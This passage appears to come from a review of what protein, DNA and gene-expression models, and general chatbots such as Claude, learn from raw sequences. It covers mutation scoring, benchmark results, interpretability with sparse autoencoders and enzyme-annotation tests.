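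ESMFold2, which Biohub released in May 2026, works in a similar way. The developers froze the parameters of the largest ESMC and trained new networks on top of it, Biohub's *ESMC* model card explains, so the structures could not change what the language model had learned. Biohub's *ESMFold2* model card lists the Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold's database of predictions as the training data for the new networks. The system can also take an alignment as an extra input, which makes it possible to see how far the language model replaces one. *Biological Molecules as Language* gives these results from FoldBench, a collection of structure prediction tests:

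| Test | ESMFold2, no alignment | Chai-1, no alignment | ESMFold2, with alignment | AlphaFold 3, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins (lDDT, where 1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Protein bound to DNA (% with the interface right) | 80 | 71 | 79 | 82 |

On single proteins, the language model makes up for most of the missing alignment. An alignment still adds 0.04, so either ESMC has not captured everything that a direct search for related proteins would find, or ESMFold2 cannot extract it. Antibodies are an exception to AlphaFold's usual advantage from alignments. ESMFold2 predicted how they attach to their targets better without an alignment than AlphaFold 3 did with one, according to Biohub (2026).

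### Scoring a mutation

A protein language model can estimate the effect of a mutation without any additional network. Researchers hide the residue in question, let the model predict it, and compare two of the probabilities:

score = log p(mutant residue) − log p(original residue).

Suppose the model gives the mutant residue a probability of 0.02 and the original 0.40. The mutant is then 20 times less likely than the original, and the score is ln 0.02 − ln 0.40, or about −3.0. A score near zero suggests a harmless change, and a strongly negative one suggests damage. The estimate is zero-shot because the model's training data included no mutations labelled harmful or harmless. It relies on evolution having already removed most sequences that don't work.

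The formula above also takes little compute. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with recomputing the probability of the whole sequence for every single-residue change, which would take 1.71 million runs of the model for a protein of 300 residues. The formula takes 300 runs, one for each position, because one run gives the probabilities of all 20 amino acids at that position.

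Researchers test such scores with deep mutational scanning, which measures how thousands of variants of one protein perform. The main collection of these experiments is ProteinGym, a benchmark that Notin and colleagues published in 2023. It has 217 sets of measurements for substitutions, covering activity, binding, stability, the amount of protein that cells produce, and the growth or survival of the organism. People in the field call all of these "fitness". The benchmark uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare a model's ranking of the variants with the laboratory ranking. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

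Eris (2026), in *No Generation without Representation*, gives average scores for models that take only the protein's own sequence:

| Model | Parameters | Training task | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 600 million | Hidden residues | 0.420 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | Hidden residues | 0.414 |
| ProGen3 | 3 billion | Mainly next residue | 0.392 |
| ProGen2 | 6.4 billion | Next residue | 0.391 |
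| Proust | 309 million | Next residue | 0.390 |

Proust, Eris's own model, took 40 GPU-hours to train, about 1/62 of the computation used to train ESM-2. It nearly matched models ten to twenty times its size, so size matters little here. Like other models of its kind, it did worse on stability (0.34) than on activity (0.42).

These correlations are well above zero but moderate, and a much simpler method comes close. Hou and colleagues tested a model that only counts how often each amino acid appears in each column of an alignment, ignoring all relations between positions. Its correlation averaged about 0.36 across the 154 ProteinGym experiments they used. The two averages cover slightly different sets of experiments, but the language models' lead is clearly small. Unlike the simpler method, the language models don't need an alignment of related sequences for each new protein.

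### Why larger models can score worse

Larger protein models predict hidden residues better, and they predict contacts better as long as they have enough data. With mutations, the improvement stops and then reverses. Hou and colleagues list three families in which this happens:

- ESM-2 with 650 million or 3 billion parameters does better than ESM-2 with 15 billion.
- xTrimoPGLM with 3 billion does better than the versions with 10 billion and 100 billion.
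- ProGen3 with 1 billion or 3 billion does better than the versions with 10 billion and 46 billion.

Their explanation starts from the fact that the probabilities at each position must add up to one. A model that has learned nothing gives every amino acid 0.05, so every mutation scores zero. A model that is almost certain of the original residue might give it 0.999, leaving 0.001 to be split among the other 19. The average mutation then scores about −10, whether the position is vital or unimportant. Neither model's scores separate harmful mutations from harmless ones. Since training rewards a model for giving the true residue a high probability, larger models move towards near-certainty.

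In laboratory experiments on PTEN, a heavily studied human protein, about 20% of mutations were harmful and most of the rest were not, so the measurements form two groups. The smallest ESM-2 model gave nearly all the mutations scores close to zero, and the largest gave most of them strongly negative scores. Both models' scores had correlations below 0.3 with the measurements. A version with 150 million parameters reproduced the two groups, and its scores had correlations of 0.55 with cell growth and 0.46 with stability.

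Across the 154 experiments, ESM-2 models did best on proteins whose residues they typically gave a probability of about 0.3. On those proteins, models of different sizes performed about equally well. Performance also peaked at intermediate probabilities in many other models with different architectures and training data, although the peak was weaker in those that predict the next residue. Models trained on the alignment of a single protein family did not show this pattern.

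The typical probability a model gives a protein's residues also depends on factors unrelated to the protein's fitness, including how many of the protein's relatives were in the training data and the model's random seed. The five ESM-1v models differ only in their seeds, but one gave the residues of a certain protein a typical probability of 0.33 and another gave them 0.10.

Hou and colleagues also divided the task into finding the positions where mutations do harm and telling which of the 19 possible replacements at a position are worst. The models are much better at the first part, and the hump comes from that part. On the second part, no model in ProteinGym averages more than 0.3.

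Weinstein and colleagues had offered a different explanation, that larger models do worse because they estimate the distribution of natural sequences too well. That distribution reflects ancestry as well as fitness, since a sequence can be common simply because many living species inherited it from the same ancestor. Hou and colleagues reply that the models' probabilities often fail to match the real distribution of a protein's relatives, so better estimation cannot be the whole reason. Their own evidence is mostly correlational, because they compared finished models of different sizes and did not train new ones to change one factor at a time.

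The larger models may still contain the information. When developers fine-tune protein models on measured mutations, the larger ones tend to do better. Hou and colleagues expect this because fine-tuned models no longer rely on the ratio of two probabilities to estimate fitness. At least part of the decline therefore comes from using that ratio as the score, not from what the models have learned. The decline also doesn't appear for proteins that a model has learned poorly, such as artificial ones with few natural relatives, because the model is not yet overconfident about them.

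So the same training can improve one unspecified ability while making another worse, at least as researchers usually measure them.

### Evolutionary statistics or physics

Biohub describes ESMC as a "world model" that has internalised the physical rules governing proteins. It reasons that evolution keeps the proteins that work, so the patterns in billions of sequences reflect the physics that makes those proteins work. But a model could learn these patterns without learning the physics. For example, it might store the fact that two positions vary together but be unable to predict how an unfamiliar chain would behave.

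Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) investigated this with ESM-2 in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. They started from a mistake that structure predictors built on language models consistently make. Cells can produce several versions of a protein from one gene, and some versions lack part of the usual chain. The predictors tended to give a shortened version the usual structure with a piece missing, even when the remaining chain could not plausibly hold that shape. A physical calculation would account for the missing support.

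They then measured directly how ESM-2's predictions at one position depend on the residue at another. Their method, the categorical Jacobian, replaces the residue at position i with each of the 20 amino acids in turn and records the change in the model's output for each of the 20 amino acids at position j. They condensed the resulting 20 × 20 table for each pair of positions into one number, and high numbers indicate contacts. Unlike Rao's regression, the method needs no known structures, which removes the concern that some of the contact information came from the regression rather than the protein model. They also used the method to compare ESM-2 with older statistical models, each fitted to a single alignment, and found that ESM-2 contains the same kind of information about which residues vary together.

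In another test, researchers hid most of a protein's sequence and uncovered it in different ways. ESM-2 was best at recovering contacts, the pairs of residues that touch, when it had the short stretches of sequence around those residues. This suggests that it recognises two familiar fragments and has stored the fact that they go together. A model that worked out the fold of the whole chain should depend much more on the rest of the sequence.

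Other results support this. Hou and colleagues found that the ESM models predict fitness best on the proteins where their probabilities most closely follow the pattern of conservation among related proteins. The weaker results on stability are also consistent with this, because stability depends directly on the physical forces within a protein, and models that also take the protein's structure as input predict stability better.

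Biohub's strongest evidence for its view comes from laboratory tests. Its researchers used ESMFold2 to design small proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology, and between 36% and 88% of the designs worked, depending on the target. The designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so ESMFold2 was not simply copying known proteins. But it learned from structures as well as sequences, so its success can't show what ESMC learned from sequences alone. Zhang and colleagues examined ESM-2, and ESMC might have learned something more general because it was trained on 56 times as many sequences. The existing evidence favours the view that ESM-2 relies on stored statistics, but leaves the question open for ESMC.

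For many purposes, it makes little difference whether a model has learned the mechanism behind what it predicts. Cai and colleagues point out that a model can predict accurately without having done so. Evolution has in effect tested an enormous number of mutations, and a summary of the results is useful even if it doesn't explain them. Models trained without labelled mutations often match or beat models trained with them, because the labels are few and mostly concern well-studied genes. ESM-2 can also score mutations in a protein that was not in its training data.

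The distinction matters most for proteins unlike any known natural protein, where stored statistics would help little but a physical model would still work. It also affects how far users can trust a score for an ordinary protein. Although language models were supposed to make alignments of related proteins unnecessary, Hou and colleagues recommend using one to check the model. They suggest comparing the model's probabilities with those from a simple count of amino acids in the alignment, and relying on the model only if the correlation across positions is at least about 0.5.

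## What DNA and gene-expression models learn without labels

Only a small part of an organism's DNA encodes proteins. Much of the rest helps control when and where genes are active, or has no known function. DNA language models train on the DNA itself, a chain of four kinds of nucleotide that biologists write as A, C, G and T. They are usually trained to fill in hidden letters or to predict the next letter from those before it.

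A model that has learned nothing gives each letter a probability of 0.25, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Doing much better requires some information about what a stretch of DNA does. Cells read protein-coding DNA three letters at a time, and each group of three, called a codon, stands for one amino acid. The third letter often makes no difference. For example, GGA, GGC, GGG and GGT all stand for glycine. A model that keeps track of its place in the codon can lower its loss by being less confident about third letters. In plants and animals, stretches called introns interrupt most genes, and cells cut them out and join the remaining parts, called exons. Introns nearly always begin with GT and end with AG, so a model that recognises the boundaries predicts those letters better.

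### Evo 2 and disease genes

The best-known model that predicts the next nucleotide is Evo 2. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with NVIDIA and several universities, released it in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in March 2026. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), Evo 2 trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans, and can take in a million nucleotides at once. Its versions with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters trained on 1, 2.4 and 9.3 trillion nucleotides respectively, so differences between them may come from data as well as size.

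The standard test of Evo 2 uses BRCA1, a human gene for a protein that repairs damaged DNA. Some variants of it raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In 2018 Findlay and colleagues published laboratory measurements of how 3,893 single-letter changes affected the gene's function. NVIDIA's *Zero-shot prediction of BRCA1 variant effects with Evo 2* explains how to compare the model with these measurements. Researchers take the 8,192 letters around a change, have the model compute the probability of that window with and without the change, and subtract:

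score = log p(window with the variant) − log p(original window).

The protein score compared two probabilities at one hidden position. The Evo 2 score compares whole sequences, because a mutation also changes how well the model predicts the letters that follow it. In one example with the smallest model, a mutation lowered the average log-probability per letter from −0.952952 to −0.953219. Over the window's 8,192 letters, that difference adds up to about 2.2, which makes the sequence about nine times less likely. This variant was not among those that disabled the gene, but one that did disable it made its window only 1.6 times less likely.

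Individual scores are therefore unreliable, but they are informative across many variants. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen damaging variant gets a worse score than a randomly chosen tolerated one. On the full set of variants, NVIDIA reports an AUROC of 0.74 for the smallest Evo 2 model and 0.87 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

Some published figures for BRCA1 are higher, but they measure different things. Arc Institute reports over 90% accuracy, but accuracy depends on where researchers set the cut-off and on how many of the variants are damaging. ScienceBlog's *DNA Has a Language*, an account of the *Nature* paper, gives an AUROC of 0.95, which comes from a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal numbers. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a similar classifier on variants from ClinVar, a public database of variants and their effects on health. It reached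 0.997 on 839,000 variants, according to Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*. Both classifiers show that Evo 2's internal numbers contain useful information, but their developers trained them to recognise harmful variants, so they specified that ability.

The zero-shot score is better evidence of an unspecified ability. Evo 2 had trained on a reference copy of the human genome, but Goodfire states that its training data contained no human genetic variation, so it had not trained on the test variants or any labels for them. It did best on variants in the non-coding parts of BRCA1, which protein models can't assess. ScienceBlog reports that it outperformed every other model in the comparison on these variants, including some trained specifically to predict how cells cut out introns.

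Tests on other genes and species have been less favourable. *Beyond the Black Box* examined ACVRL1, a gene involved in an inherited disorder of the blood vessels. The 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 scored 0.797 on 309 variants, but only 13 were benign, so the uncertainty range was 0.66 to 0.92. On 39 variants that several tools could all score, Evo 2 reached 0.708, while AlphaMissense, which adapts AlphaFold using data on how common variants are in human populations, reached 0.935. Another group tested Evo 2 on domesticated animals, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.921 for that test. The figure fell to 0.844 when the group compared only variants of the same type, so part of the higher figure came from distinguishing types of mutation, which is easier than judging which of two similar mutations is harmful.

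Giving DNA models sequences from related species as input still helps, as it does for protein models. Cai and colleagues point to GPN-MSA, which takes aligned sequences from 100 vertebrate genomes and predicts harmful variants better than models that take a single sequence.

### Features that match gene boundaries

Goodfire and the Arc Institute also looked for biological concepts inside Evo 2. Individual internal numbers are hard to interpret, so they used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that Biohub applied to ESMC. If x is the list of internal numbers at one position in the DNA, the autoencoder computes

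f = TopK(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. TopK keeps only the largest entries of f and sets the others to zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild x from a few active features. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a version that limits the number of active features across a whole batch of positions, so some positions can have more than others. The researchers trained this version on high-quality reference genomes, half from organisms whose cells have a nucleus and half from organisms whose cells don't.

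They then compared the features with existing genome annotations. Some features were active throughout protein-coding sequences, and others at the boundaries between exons and introns or on genes for the RNA molecules that help build proteins. Other features corresponded to DNA that encodes a helix or a sheet, two common local shapes in folded proteins. This is striking because the model was trained only on nucleotides, while the shape depends on the amino acids that the codons specify. In one region of the *E. coli* genome, Goodfire found that these features lined up with the structure that AlphaFold 3 predicted for the protein. ScienceBlog adds that some of the features correctly marked out a woolly mammoth gene.

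These examples were not a random sample of the network's features. The team concentrated on layer 26 of the 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model because its features initially looked the most biologically interesting. In *contrastive feature search*, Mukherjee explains that the team started from a known concept and looked for a feature to match it, whereas researchers usually start from a feature and try to work out what it means. The team's approach is efficient, but it can't reveal anything that biologists haven't already named, and it doesn't show how many features correspond to nothing recognisable.

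*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more systematic test, with 55 evaluations based on annotations of the human genome. The autoencoder's features were easier to interpret than Evo 2's raw internal numbers in 42 of them. In 26 of those 42, the match had an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines precision P, the share of a feature's activity that falls on the annotated DNA, with recall R, the share of the annotated DNA that the feature covers:

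F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A feature that covered 80% of exons, with 62% of its activity inside them, would score about 0.7. Features that match this well do much better than chance but still make many errors.

A match with an annotation also doesn't show that Evo 2 uses the feature to predict the next letter. Researchers tested this in Othello-GPT by changing its internal representation of the board, and the predicted moves changed to fit. Goodfire had only early results from changing Evo 2's features. But recognising a boundary lowers the loss, so the network probably does use these features.

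### In-context learning without human language

Many researchers have attributed in-context learning to properties of human language, such as the parallel phrasing of nearby sentences. Evo 2 provided a way to test this because it was trained with about as much computation as a mid-sized language model, but on no human language. Breslow and colleagues compared it with Alibaba's Qwen3 family of language models, using only base models.

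The researchers needed tasks that could be written with the four letters of DNA, so they used strings of eight bits, of which there are 256. GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, combined 30 basic operations into 100 rules that turn one string into another. Some rules flip every bit or reverse the order of the bits, and others depend on whether there are more ones than zeros. The researchers checked the rules by hand and used a program to confirm that no two gave the same result for every string.

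In each trial with Evo 2, two randomly chosen nucleotides stood for 0 and 1, and a third separated the examples. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, the string 01011100 becomes ACACCCAA. Qwen3 received the same tasks written in randomly chosen digits. Each model received between 1 and 128 examples of a rule and then a new string to transform. An answer counted as correct only if all eight symbols were right, so a random string of the two symbols would be correct once in 256 tries on average.

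A better guess is to repeat whichever output appeared most often in the examples. This works for rules that nearly always give the same output, but it takes no account of the new string. With one example, Evo 2 did far worse than this guess. Its accuracy then rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each doubling added about the same amount:

accuracy ≈ a + b·log₂(number of examples).

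With 128 examples, the two larger Evo 2 models had accuracy above 40%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was close to 35%. The simple guess did not improve with more examples. The largest Evo 2 model reliably beat it from 16 examples onward, the middle one from 32 and the smallest from 64. At 128 examples, all the Qwen3 models except the smallest also reliably beat it. Qwen3's accuracy rose with model size, while Evo 2's rose sharply from 1 to 7 billion parameters and then hardly changed.

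The two families were good at different rules. Breslow and colleagues counted how many of the eight input bits could affect the output. Both models were almost perfect when none could and about equally good when one could. When four bits mattered, Qwen3 fell below 20% while Evo 2 stayed above 40%. With all eight, both were near 20%. These are results for some individual rules, at 128 examples:

| Rule | Evo 2, 40 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
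|---|---|---|
| Copy the last bit to every position, then shift right | 50% | 100% |
| Repeat the string unchanged | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Flip every bit | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flip every bit, then set the first half to zero | 87.5% | 25% |
| Rotate left by one place, then flip every bit | 37.5% | 0% |

Qwen3 was also better at rules that depend on the number of ones in the string. Each percentage comes from only eight trials, so 62.5% means five correct answers, and the figures in individual rows are imprecise. The researchers suggest that Evo 2 had few natural examples of shifts to learn from. Inserting or deleting a single letter in a gene changes how every later codon is read and usually ruins the protein, so such changes rarely survive.

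The language model Qwen3 could hardly repeat a string, largely because the format was unfamiliar and nothing marked where an input ended and its output began. It repeated strings easily when the examples had arrows and line breaks. Its scores also rose sharply when the researchers used actual zeros and ones, probably because its training text included exercises with bits. Evo 2, by contrast, had trained entirely on long runs of a few symbols. Arc Institute presents the result as Evo 2 outperforming Qwen3, but Breslow and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that Evo 2 is better at in-context learning.

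The experiment shows that in-context learning can arise without training on human language. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, since the rules were artificial and the code for 0 and 1 changed from trial to trial. Simple copying, which a basic induction head performs, can't explain how it flipped every bit, because the output differs from the input at every position. Evo 2 also improved with examples on a real biological task, recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells start to read a gene.

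The structure of the training data may still matter. DNA has repeats and other regularities, and may share with language whatever property in-context learning depends on. In-context learning doesn't require a pure transformer either, because most of Evo 2's architecture combines attention with convolutions, which apply the same learned pattern detector at every position. The researchers did not look for the circuits responsible for this ability.

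### No DNA model leads on every task

Broader comparisons don't support the idea that a large enough DNA model will be good at everything in genomics, although Evo 2's results might suggest it. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested 40 of other researchers' DNA models on 100 classification tasks. They froze each model and trained a logistic regression on its internal numbers, so the tests measured how much information a simple classifier could extract from them.

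Larger models did better on average, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between size and overall score. The correlation was 0.59 for predicting chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, but only 0.24 for predicting which stretches of DNA are open to other molecules. In 25 pairs, a model beat another at least five times its size. The abstract calls the gains from scale "modest and inconsistent", which understates the average trend but is fair for many individual tasks.

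Enformer ranked in the middle overall but scored highest on several gene-regulation tasks. Its developers had trained it with labels, which were laboratory measurements of gene regulation.

The classifiers also needed many labelled examples to extract the information that the models may contain. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1, Ledneva and colleagues found that the average across all models was 0.49 with all the labelled data, 0.25 with ten examples and 0.11 with one. With a single example, predictions of DNA methylation, a chemical modification that affects gene activity, were almost no better than chance.

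*The DNA dialect*, by Veiner and Supek, reviews earlier comparisons and similarly concludes that no model dominates, and that the choice of training data and a design suited to the task often matter more than size. One model it describes, Species-LM, was trained only on DNA just before and after the coding regions of genes, and learned to recognise the short sequences there that regulatory molecules attach to. Some models trained on RNA recover which letters pair up when an RNA molecule folds, much as ESM-2 recovers contacts. But Cai and colleagues cite a test of 21 such models in which most did no better than a plain encoding of the letters once the testers had removed close relatives of the training sequences.

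### Gene-expression models and simple baselines

Every cell in a body has nearly the same DNA, but a neuron and a liver cell use different genes. Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in a cell, which shows how active the gene is. Geneformer and scGPT, two well-known models of such data, treat genes as tokens and cells as texts. Geneformer takes the genes in order of activity, while scGPT pairs each gene with a rough level of activity. Both learned by predicting parts of the data from the rest, using measurements from tens of millions of cells and no labels for what the genes do.

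Genes that work together tend to be active together, so this training teaches the models something about biological processes. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) trained an autoencoder on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and obtained 82,525 active features. About 52% of them matched at least one entry in five databases of gene functions and interactions. But the study found very little information about which genes control others. This makes sense given the training task, which rewards a model for learning that two genes are active together, whether one switches on the other or a third controls both.

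The models have also done less well than simple methods at tasks their developers hoped they would pick up. Cai and colleagues review the evidence:

- Kedzierska and colleagues (2025) tested Geneformer and scGPT without fine-tuning and found that their internal numbers were no more useful than simple baselines.
- Boiarsky and colleagues (2024) showed that an ordinary logistic regression rivalled scBERT, a related model, on the task its developers had reported.
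- Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues (2025) compared deep learning models with linear ones at predicting how switching a gene on or off changes the activity of the others. The deep models did no better.

The last result is the most damaging, because a main reason for building these models is to predict the effects of such changes, called perturbations. In several studies, simply using the average of the training data as the prediction was at least as accurate as using the models. That average is the same whichever gene the experimenters change, so it includes no information about which gene was changed.

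The average may do well partly because of how researchers score the predictions. Cells in a perturbation experiment often differ from untreated cells in ways that have little to do with the particular gene. On common measures, a model can score well by predicting only this shared difference. Miller and colleagues replied in 2026 with measures calibrated between an uninformative average at the low end and a prediction known to be good at the high end. Several deep learning models beat the simple baselines on these measures. Cai and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent tie came from the scoring. The reply weakens the claim that deep models learn nothing specific about perturbations. But some of these models were trained on perturbation experiments, so their success doesn't show that the ability comes from unlabelled data alone.

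In 2026, Souza and Mehta retested how useful single-cell models' internal representations are, and the results were again unfavorable. They found that representations with no trained parameters could match the models on the usual benchmarks. Another method, GenePT, represents each gene with a language model's numerical encoding of a written description of that gene. Its results suggest that some of what single-cell models learn is already in the scientific literature.

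Geneformer has nonetheless made at least one prediction that was useful for choosing experiments. Its developers simulated deleting genes from heart cells by removing them from the input and measuring how the model's representation of the cell changed. The simulations pointed to possible treatment targets for a heart muscle disease, and laboratory experiments supported them.

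## What general-purpose chatbots do with raw protein and DNA sequences

ESM-2 and Evo 2 were trained only on sequences, whereas general-purpose chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are trained mostly on human-written text. Biologists have usually assumed that a chatbot can discuss proteins but do little with a raw amino acid sequence, while a protein language model can analyze the sequence but not discuss it. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) call this the "default operating assumption".

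The assumption was reasonable because a protein sequence contains no words a model could know from English, and a chatbot's tokenizer splits it into arbitrary pieces. Qwen3 could hardly repeat eight symbols in an unfamiliar format. Most leading chatbots can recite the sequence of green fluorescent protein, which makes cells glow under a microscope, but many papers print that sequence, so reciting it doesn't require general knowledge of proteins.

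### Proteins that almost nobody writes about

In the blog post *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, written with Leo Tianlai Chen, Tu (2026) avoided famous proteins by testing 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea, drawn from 167 families of unknown function. No family had a solved structure or more than three papers about it. Tu cut each protein sequence at five points, gave the model everything before each cut, and asked for the next ten residues, but scored only the first.

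Each model also had to continue a shuffled copy of every protein. Shuffling keeps the same residues but puts them in a random order, so a model that merely guesses common amino acids does equally well on both versions. The measure is therefore

gap = accuracy on real proteins − accuracy on shuffled proteins.

| Model | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3, 3 billion parameters (protein model) | 32.5 |
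| ProtGPT3, 10 billion parameters (protein model) | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters (protein model) | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 14 models from other developers | 0 to 2.9 |

Fable 5.2 correctly predicted 54% of the residues in real proteins and 9% in shuffled ones. The comparison with ESM-2 is unfair because ESM-2 normally uses the residues on both sides of a gap. When given both sides, ESM-2 correctly predicted 34.6%, still less than Fable 5.2.

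Fable 5.2 had not simply memorised these proteins. Tu and Chen added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no earlier relative that shared half or more of their residues. The latest Claude models could still predict them. They also did better on families with more members, as protein language models do. Written descriptions are unlikely to explain this, because some of the families have no papers about them. These models probably saw a great many protein sequences in training and learned the statistics of protein families from them.

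Mungall and Joachimiak, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, repeated the test on 136 of the cut points and found a weaker effect. They used Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, the older Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. All four can write out reasoning before they answer, and an "effort" setting controls how much. At high effort, Fable 5.2 was right on 41.2% of real proteins and 11.8% of shuffled ones. At low effort, it was right on 25.0% and 7.4%. Tu's figure for the same questions was 58.8%. Opus 5.5 scored 19.1% on real proteins at high effort, about half of Tu's figure for that model. Mungall and Joachimiak ran Opus 4.6 and Neon only at low effort, and neither did better on real proteins than on shuffled ones.

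Mungall and Joachimiak suspect that part of the difference comes from how the software picks an answer, though they did not test this. Suppose a model gives the right residue a probability of 0.4 and every other residue less. Software that always takes the most probable token will be right every time, while software that draws at random according to the probabilities will be right 40% of the time. Tu used the first method wherever a model allowed it, and Mungall and Joachimiak had to use the second for Claude. The gap between real and shuffled proteins persisted in both newer Claude models, but its size clearly depends on the set-up.

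### Noticing that an enzyme has lost a vital residue

Predicting residues doesn't much help the biologists who label proteins in databases. One recurring problem for them is proteins that look like enzymes but don't work as enzymes. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction, and usually a few catalytic residues do the essential chemistry. By various estimates, 5% to 15% of proteins in enzyme families have lost their activity. Software that recognises only the family will label them as working enzymes.

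Mungall and Joachimiak tested whether chatbots make the same mistake. They took 20 active kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and changed a single letter in each sequence. One set of mutants lost a catalytic aspartate, and another lost a lysine that helps hold ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. The researchers also changed one active-site residue in each of 20 other enzymes. The models had to classify each protein as active or inactive and name any missing catalytic residue.

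Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon classified all 20 original kinases as active and none of the 20 aspartate mutants. The lysine mutants were harder to classify, and Opus 5.5 labeled 7 of the 20 as active.

A model could achieve this result by treating every altered protein as broken. The researchers therefore made 58 decoys. Each had the same kind of substitution in the same protein as one of the mutants, but at a position with no known function. Half of these positions were at least 46 residues from the nearest catalytic residue.

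| Classified as active | Original proteins | Catalytic mutants | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 38 of 38 | 3 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 38 | 8 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| Opus 4.6 (low effort) | 34 of 38 | 45 of 58 | 50 of 58 |

The first two models respond to where the change is. Because the decoys avoided conserved positions, the test doesn't show how these models would treat a change at an evolutionarily conserved position that plays no part in catalysis. The proteins are also well known, so a model might recognise a kinase and recall which residues it needs. The model would still have to find the right place in the sequence and detect that the letter there was wrong. Neon did not take the decoy test.

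Nobody measured whether the mutants or decoys would work in a cell, so the test shows sensitivity to the change, not whether the predictions were correct. Losing a catalytic residue usually disables an enzyme, but not always.

Recall did explain the results on another 20 natural proteins, which the database UniProt names as inactive kinases. The three newer models each classified 18 or 19 as inactive, and nearly all of those answers also gave the protein a name containing "inactive" or "pseudokinase". The UniProt name is probably wrong for two of the 20, both from the plant *Arabidopsis*, because researchers had purified the relevant part of each protein and found that it could attach phosphate to itself. Every model still classified both as inactive.

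In another case the models gave a different answer from the database and were probably right. UniProt places the catalytic aspartate of a bacterial enzyme called YrfG at position 9, but Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon all placed it at position 16. Mungall and Joachimiak found seven related enzymes whose catalytic residue is supported by experimental evidence, and in all seven that residue lines up with position 16. In predicted structures, position 16 is also next to the magnesium ion that the reaction needs, while position 9 is more than 20 ångströms away. The models were therefore not just repeating the database entry, although they may have relied on information about the related enzymes.

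The models made two main kinds of mistake. Sometimes a model identified a neighbouring residue as the catalytic one. When the researchers replaced a glutamate at position 318 of one enzyme, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the glutamate at 317 instead and classified the enzyme as active. In other cases a model noticed that the residue was missing but argued that another one nearby would do its job. This does happen in a natural kinase called WNK1, but here the model was explaining away a change that the researchers had made. The models gave wrong answers as confidently as right ones, so a user could not have told them apart without checking.

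### Domains, contacts and folds

Mungall and Joachimiak set two further tasks. In the first, the models had to find a protein's domains, which are parts that recur in many proteins and usually fold by themselves. A correct answer had to include the domain's family in the Pfam database and its start and end positions. The second task used crystal structures released from August 2026 onwards. Twelve of the proteins had no close relative with an earlier published structure. The models had to label each residue as part of a helix, a strand or neither, and predict 20 pairs of residues that touch despite being far apart in the sequence.

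| | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Neon | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct domain family, 45 proteins | 39 | 35 | 20 | 7 |
| Correct family, 15 proteins from obscure families | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain wrongly assigned, 60 shuffled proteins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Helix, strand or neither (% correct, 12 proteins) | 76 | 73 | 69 | 54 |
| Predicted contacts that were real (%, 12 proteins) | 37 | 19 | 28 | 8 |

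Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 also placed domain boundaries well, averaging 0.85 on the usual overlap score for the 45 proteins where they had the right family. The score is the number of residues in both the predicted and the true domain, divided by the number in at least one of them. If a model places a domain at residues 11 to 110 and the database lists it at 21 to 120, the score is 90/110, or about 0.82.

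Shuffled proteins make the domain result more convincing because a real domain depends on the order of its residues, but they are a poor control for features that depend mainly on which residues are present. Stretches that cross a cell membrane consist largely of water-repelling residues, and some shuffled proteins contain such a stretch by chance. The three newer models reported a membrane helix in 12 to 15 of the 60 shuffled proteins, and these reports were not necessarily errors.

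In the structure test, labelling every residue with the protein's most common state would score 57%, and picking pairs at random would find real contacts 2% of the time. Fable 5.2 did much better than both, but its accuracy on contacts varied widely. It got 18 of 19 contacts right for part of one human enzyme and none for two other proteins, although it predicted helices and strands about equally well on all three. It correctly identified the function of only five of the 12 proteins. Two copies of a Claude model graded those answers, which isn't ideal because two of the three models they graded were also Claude models.

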